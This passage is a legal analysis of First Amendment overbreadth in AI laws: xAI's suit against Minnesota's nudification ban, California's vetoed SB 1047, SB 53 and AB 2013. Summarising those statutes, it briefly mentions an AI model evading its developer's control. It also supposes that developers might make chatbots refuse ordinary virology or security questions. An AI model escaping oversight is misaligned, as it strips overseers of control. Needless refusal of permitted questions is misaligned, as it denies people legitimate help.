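The Minnesota Legislature's act, *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, defines nudifying as altering or generating an image so that it shows an identifiable person's "intimate part" that the original did not show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the individual depicted. The act prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them, and it prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. It exempts services that require technical skill from the user, so it probably doesn't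 cover conventional photo editors. It does not penalize the user who types the prompt.

A company can violate the act even if the person shown consented, the company did not know about the image, and nobody ever shared it. The act has no exception for news, art, medicine or satire. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use". A person shown in an image can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

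Much of the overbreadth problem comes from the definition of "intimate part." Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reports that it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast of any human being. The legislature borrowed the definition from the state's sexual assault statutes, where a long list makes sense because it describes where one person may not touch another. In a law about pictures, the same list covers a man's bare chest and a woman in running shorts. The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606 Latest Draft* (2025) had used a narrower definition from the state's law on sexual deepfakes, limited to genitals, the pubic area, the anus and female nipples.

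### Sorting the applications

Realistic sexual images of adults who did not consent to them are the core of the law's plainly legitimate sweep. The state cites *Casillas* to call such images unprotected, but that decision upheld a restriction under strict scrutiny without creating a new category of unprotected speech. This doesn't change the overbreadth count, because an application that survives strict scrutiny is constitutional. The harder problem is that *Casillas* concerned sharing real images, while HF 1606 punishes a company when its tool makes a fake one. The state argues that the injury to dignity occurs when the image is made, and that the tool has by then delivered it to one person, the user. This argument sensibly extends *Casillas*, but the decision doesn't establish it.

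Sexual images of real children also count in the state's favor. The state cites *Ferber* to argue that all AI-generated child pornography is unprotected, which is too broad after *Free Speech Coalition* (2002). But HF 1606 covers only identifiable people, so it mostly excludes the invented children at issue in that case. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, which will decide the appeal over HF 1606, applied strict scrutiny and upheld a conviction over an altered picture of a real child. HF 1606 goes further than such cases, however, because a parent who asks an AI tool to show a fully dressed toddler in a swimsuit on a beach would get an image that shows an inner thigh.

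Images that consenting adults make of themselves are generally protected. A couple might make a nude picture for their own use, or a shopper might try on swimwear in a virtual fitting room. The act treats these images like images made without consent.

Satire is also protected, but it is less clear how much of it the act covers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives as examples images of a male politician as a shirtless strongman and of two heavyset governors, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The state answers that the realism requirement exempts all parody, because nobody takes parody for fact. The requirement does exempt cartoons and crude composites. But it is met if a reasonable viewer would believe that the *body part* belongs to the politician, and a viewer could believe that about a photorealistic chest while knowing that the wrestling match never happened.

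### xAI's argument and the state's reply

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and its image tool Grok Imagine, sued on July 27, 2026. The company accepts that Minnesota may act against people who distribute fake nudes without consent, but says that HF 1606 goes "far beyond that goal", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law*. It objects that the act covers images without nudity, images with political or artistic value, and images whose subjects consented. It also says that the act is content-based, and that existing laws on sexual deepfakes are less restrictive. One is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets publication without consent and exempts matters of public concern.

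The state's fullest reply is the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Its best argument is that xAI has not met its burden of proof. Under *Moody*, xAI has to show how the act's unconstitutional applications compare with the rest, and the company offered a few vivid examples and the word "many". As evidence of the act's lawful applications, the state could quote xAI's own complaint, which reports more than 70,000 referrals to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026 and 244 arrests. Those figures measure abuse that xAI caught across its whole service, and they don't show how many Minnesota images would violate the act. But the burden is xAI's, and on this record a court could easily find that it has not shown a lopsided ratio of unconstitutional to lawful applications.

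The state is less persuasive when it explains what the act means. Answering the objection about images without nudity, it distinguishes a photograph of a swimmer in a Speedo from an AI image that puts a clothed person in one, and says the act covers the AI image. It also says that shirtless satire is acceptable if made with something like Photoshop, which implies that the automated version can be illegal. A defender of the act could have urged a narrowing construction that limited "intimate part" to exposed sexual anatomy. The state did suggest asking the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret the term, but its own examples support xAI's broad reading.

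On consent, the state says an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld a ban on breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The court was not persuaded by the example of a teacher who wanted to copy clips from a DVD, because the teacher could show the same clips another way. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a digital lock works the same way whatever the disc contains, whereas HF 1606 applies only if the finished picture shows certain body parts. A camera also cannot replace an AI tool for someone who wants to see an imagined body, such as a patient considering surgery.

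The state also denies that xAI may assert its users' rights. An overbreadth challenger can assert other people's rights only if it can be expected to argue for them vigorously, and xAI forbids users to nudify real people and has sued some who did. xAI's interests do differ from those of the abusers, but the overbreadth doctrine protects lawful speakers, such as the satirist and the swimwear shopper, and xAI has a commercial reason to keep serving them. Finally, the state argues that providing an image tool is conduct and not speech, a question that courts have not settled.

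### The $50 billion figure

xAI's lawyers said that a company whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion. The multiplication is correct, since 100,000 times $500,000 is $50 billion, but the result is a ceiling. The act sets a maximum penalty, and a court could impose much less. At $5,000 per violation, the same images would cost $500 million.

The act also counts accesses, downloads and uses of the *service*, so the number of violations can differ from the number of images, since one session might produce 20 pictures. The text penalizes letting someone use a tool to nudify, not viewing the result, although Gizmodo describes the fine as applying every time someone accesses a deepfake, which would make a viral image ruinous. The size of the penalty doesn't change which images the act forbids, but it adds to the chilling effect.

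### Liability without fault

HF 1606 can make a company liable even if it didn't know about an image and wasn't careless. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the law professor Jeff Kosseff called this "basically strict liability", because it applies even to a provider that tried to prevent the use. He put more weight on the law's lack of a consent requirement. Still, he thought Minnesota might have a stronger case than California, whose election law restricted political speech. In a November analysis, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) treats state of mind as the issue the Eighth Circuit's review may settle for AI companies.

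Strict liability can suppress more protected speech than the statute's text forbids. Suppose Minnesotans ask a service for a million edits to photographs of people in a year, and 1,000 of the results would violate the act. A filter that stops 99 percent of those would still miss ten, and the company could owe up to $5 million in penalties. It might tighten the filter until it also blocks 50,000 lawful edits, or switch the feature off. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users. The state cites the company's ability to disable the feature as evidence that compliance is cheap, but disabling it would also stop the lawful edits.

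The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. *Smith* was a criminal case and HF 1606 is civil, but in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Court also barred states from imposing liability without fault in civil defamation suits.

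Minnesota can distinguish the bookseller, who could not read everything on his shelves, from a company whose software makes each image and can screen it automatically. It argues that xAI plainly knows how to detect and count illegal uses. That is a good reason to hold a careless company liable, but it doesn't explain why a careful one should be too. The distinction is also awkward for the state, which insists elsewhere that users create the images and xAI merely supplies the tool, because that makes xAI look more like the bookseller.

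A court could read a fault requirement into the ban on "allowing" users to nudify, so that it covered only companies that knew of the misuse or took no reasonable precautions. In its brief, the state defends strict liability instead. A court could also follow *Smith* and hold that the First Amendment requires some fault. xAI would then win, but not necessarily on overbreadth grounds.

### What the courts have decided so far

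Every ruling in *X.AI v. Ellison* up to early November 2026 concerned temporary relief. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31, the day before the act took effect. In his *Order*, Frank (2026) noted that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, which suggested the harm was not immediate.

On September 4, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for the state's pending motion to dismiss. Days later, he declined to block the act during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

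The Eighth Circuit granted that relief on October 2, in a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant an injunction pending appeal, so the order may mean that the panel saw some merit in xAI's case. But the panel didn't say which argument, if any, persuaded it, and it may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The same court had held delay against Mary Franson in *Kohls v. Ellison*, but she had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

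These orders therefore don't decide whether HF 1606 is overbroad, whether strict scrutiny applies, or whether xAI may assert its users' rights. The pause may also apply only to xAI. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the whole law as on hold, but according to Frank's July order, xAI had asked him to bar enforcement only against itself. If the Eighth Circuit granted no more than that, Minnesota can still enforce the act against other companies.

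## Applying the test to laws on AI models and developers

Unlike deepfake laws, which restrict particular images and recordings, laws on AI models govern how a company builds, tests and releases a system that can produce almost any text. It is unclear whether such laws restrict speech at all. Much of the dispute over this question concerned SB 1047, a California bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so no court ruled on it.

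### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models. Until 2027, it would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It would also have applied to models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A state agency would then have reset the computing thresholds each year, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only with inflation.

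The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave "precise instructions" for them. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it by acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Another clause added "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

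Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an "unreasonable risk" remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the first penalty could have reached $20 million.

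### Which version the critics attacked

Much of the criticism of SB 1047 addressed earlier drafts. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a brief against the bill by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, objects that developers had to certify to a new Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability and would not "come close" to having one. The August 2024 amendments (LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists versions from August 19 and 22) removed both the perjury certification and the division, so the perjury objection doesn't apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed. That bill instead required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the attorney general within 30 days *after* release. The amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, limited the attorney general's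 power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and added the $10 million threshold for retrained models.

Chamber of Progress also quotes an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. In it, a hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball asked how the developer could have known how the email would be used. Under the final text, the email probably wouldn't have counted, because it isn't a precise instruction for a cyberattack and the hacker wrote all the malicious code.

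The amendments partly resolved the complaint about open models. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had warned that open-source developers would face indefinite liability for what others did to their models. The final bill shifted responsibility to anyone who spent enough on retraining to cross the new threshold. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that other modified copies would not cause critical harms, which is difficult once anyone can download the model.

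### Code, outputs and prior restraint

Critics' best-known constitutional argument was that code is speech. They relied on *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish the source code of an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel sided with him in 1999, partly because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which weakened its authority as precedent. The Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Critics of SB 1047 extended the argument to model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how an AI model turns inputs into outputs. They also argued that the outputs are speech, so a state may not bar a model because of what it might tell people.

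Chamber of Progress called the bill a prior restraint, meaning a bar on speech before it is made. Courts are especially hostile to such restraints, and the typical example is a rule against publishing without an official's permission. The final bill required no such permission, but it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, and an order against releasing a particular model would look much more like a prior restraint.

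Most of these are not overbreadth arguments, because they don't depend on comparing the bill's unconstitutional applications with its lawful ones. The claims about code and outputs concern whether the First Amendment applies at all. The prior restraint claim concerns when the state intervenes, and a licensing rule can be invalid even if it covers very little speech.

### The strongest overbreadth argument, reconstructed

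One can build a better overbreadth argument from the bill's text, although the critics discussed here did not make it in this form. It assumes that releasing a model and reading its answers are both protected activities.

The argument begins with the release ban, which applied to whole models. A developer that couldn't remove a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon would also have to withhold its ability to explain a tax form or draft a petition. The catch-all clause and the phrase "unreasonable risk" might also lead a cautious developer to have its chatbot refuse ordinary questions about virology or network security. The exclusion for public information would help in court, but a developer can't easily check in advance whether each of a million answers is available elsewhere. Like the bookseller in *Smith v. California*, the developer would keep lawful material from the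 public along with the dangerous kind.

To test this, a court would sort the bill's applications. The duties to secure a model, test it and be able to shut it down regulate conduct and restrict little expression. So do the rules requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify customers large enough to train a covered model. The duties to publish protocols and audit reports raise compelled speech questions. The remaining provisions, the release ban and the duty to add safeguards, restrict a dangerous capability and little speech when applied to a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself. For a chatbot, they would often require only a filter. The challenger's best case is a developer who wants to publish a model's weights for anyone to study, because a filter is easy to remove from a downloaded copy and the only safe course may be not to publish.

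The result could depend on whether the court counts models or answers. Suppose developers finish 20 covered models in a year. Eighteen pose no unreasonable risk, one becomes safe enough with filters, and one remains too dangerous to release. The ban blocks only one of the 20 models, but that model might have given a million lawful answers for every dangerous one, so the ban would look far too broad if the court counted answers.

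But the second count is misleading, because a court would first ask whether the state may block that one model, and it would consider the lost lawful answers in deciding whether the ban was narrow enough. If preventing mass casualties justified the ban and no less restrictive measure would work, the application would be constitutional despite the lost answers. The challenger would have needed many cases in which SB 1047 blocked a model without such a justification. Those cases would probably have been rare, because the bill covered few models and banned only those that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. After *Moody*, the challenger would also have had to document them. The overbreadth argument would probably have failed even on assumptions that favor it.

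### Are weights and outputs speech?

The argument fails sooner if those assumptions are wrong. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), by the law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, argues that weights are almost never anyone's expression. An automated training process produces them, and nobody can read them in raw form. They therefore fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intend to convey a particular message and that viewers be likely to understand it.

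On this view, outputs aren't a person's speech either. A video game's designer writes a story for players, but a chatbot's developer builds a system that can produce text on nearly anything, including claims the developer doesn't know or believe. Salib and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT describing the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers presumably know little about. They agree that a state couldn't ban outputs that criticize the government. But they treat models as tools for expression, which get weaker First Amendment protection, so laws restricting them usually face intermediate scrutiny. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

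Their article appeared in June 2024, when the bill still let developers choose between certifying that a model was safe and taking precautions. Later amendments removed that choice, but the arguments about weights and outputs don't depend on it. The argument about weights is strong because it distinguishes a file of numbers from the readable source code in *Bernstein*. The argument about outputs is harder to defend, since a reader can understand a chatbot's answer whether or not a person intended it.

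*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), published in March 2026 by TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, replies to this kind of argument by relying first on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it protected a man's right to possess obscene films at home. Barthold infers that the reader's freedom to receive information is what matters, whatever the source. The cases he cites all involved human authors, as he partly acknowledges, so courts would have to extend them to AI output.

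Barthold's other argument is that AI companies exercise editorial control. He compares an AI company to a newspaper editor because it selects training data, sets training goals and decides what its model will refuse to do. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google, which suggests that they saw the pictures as reflecting the company's choices. He responds to the objection that no person chose a particular answer by citing *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a parade although they had let in many groups without editing their messages. This is a good argument against a law that dictates a chatbot's opinions but a weaker one against SB 1047, because a developer that discovers its model can design a pathogen has not made an editorial choice to publish the design. Barthold also accepts that states may regulate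 AI companies' cybersecurity, which was one of the main duties in the bill.

His use of "overbroad" can also mislead. He says that a New York bill against AI-provided professional advice fails strict scrutiny because it is "woefully overbroad", which is an argument about tailoring rather than a claim under the overbreadth doctrine. But he also lists speech the bill would suppress, such as explanations of statutes and surveys of treatment options, and an overbreadth challenger would need such a list.

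The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida. A mother sued after her teenage son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage" (WUFT, 2025). But she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, though not over the ideas it expressed.

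Conway found that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, but she left open whether they are. Courthouse News overstated this finding when it reported that she said the company's language models "are not speech". The law professor Eric Goldman criticized even the narrower finding in a 2025 blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that strings of words are speech by definition and that a court could reasonably ask only who the speaker is. He also considers the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. According to Barthold, the case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

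Each of these positions changes the overbreadth analysis of a law like SB 1047:

- If neither weights nor outputs are speech, the release ban has no unconstitutional applications to weigh, and only the publishing duties raise a First Amendment question.
- If models are tools for expression, some applications burden speech, but most would survive intermediate scrutiny and count in the state's favor.
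- If listeners' rights or editorial control protect outputs fully, the clause on "precise instructions" could look content-based, and the state might have to satisfy strict scrutiny each time it blocked a model. The challenger would then have a real list of applications to dispute, though preventing mass casualties is about as compelling as a state interest gets.
- On Conway's approach, a company may invoke its users' rights but must first explain why the output is speech.

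The last point also matters for xAI's challenge to HF 1606, since Minnesota denies that xAI may assert its users' rights.

### SB 53 and the duty to publish

On September 29, 2025, California enacted SB 53, which Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. The main change is that SB 53 doesn't ban the release of any model. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a framework for managing risk, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

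The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The scenarios include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law excludes information in a model's output if it is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook therefore doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the law merely because somebody could misuse the information.

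SB 1047 had a similar exclusion for public information. It would have mattered more there because the bill could have kept a model off the market, and the exclusion would have protected some speech from suppression. SB 53 suppresses no outputs, so its exclusion mostly limits what developers have to assess and report.

A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't prohibit any speech, so a developer's natural objection is that it compels speech. A challenger could still raise overbreadth by attacking the law on its face and claiming that it was unconstitutional to require most of the statements. But the challenger would first have to win the compelled speech argument, since otherwise there would be no invalid applications to count.

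### AB 2013 and *xAI v. Bonta*

Courts are already considering that argument in a challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must address 12 topics, including the data's sources or owners, its size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law has no threshold for company size, unlike SB 53.

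xAI sued and sought a preliminary injunction. Its First Amendment claim is not an overbreadth claim. xAI's motion asks the court to find the law unconstitutional "as applied to xAI" under the First Amendment and makes a facial claim only under the Due Process Clause, the basis for its vagueness argument. A ruling for xAI on the speech claim could therefore help other developers as precedent, but it wouldn't establish that AB 2013 is overbroad.

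Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between AI products. A user might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' views by targeting the data behind them, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

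Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test for commercial speech, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. He declined to use the more lenient *Zauderer* standard for factual, uncontroversial disclosures, although he thought the summaries might qualify. California won under the stricter test, but Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail and held only that it had not yet shown it was likely to. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him faulting the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

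On appeal, xAI argues that consumer curiosity was the only interest California asserted and that Bernal acknowledged it was not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answers that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Not all First Amendment advocates side with xAI: the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports greater transparency in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

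The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision as of November 28, and the law remained in force.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling against AB 2013 could undo other disclosure rules. SB 53 might be easier to attack in one respect, because a report on catastrophic risk has less to do with a customer's choice of product than a summary of training data does, so it is harder to call commercial speech. But California's interest in preventing mass casualties is also much stronger than its interest in informing shoppers, so SB 53 could survive even if AB 2013 is struck down.
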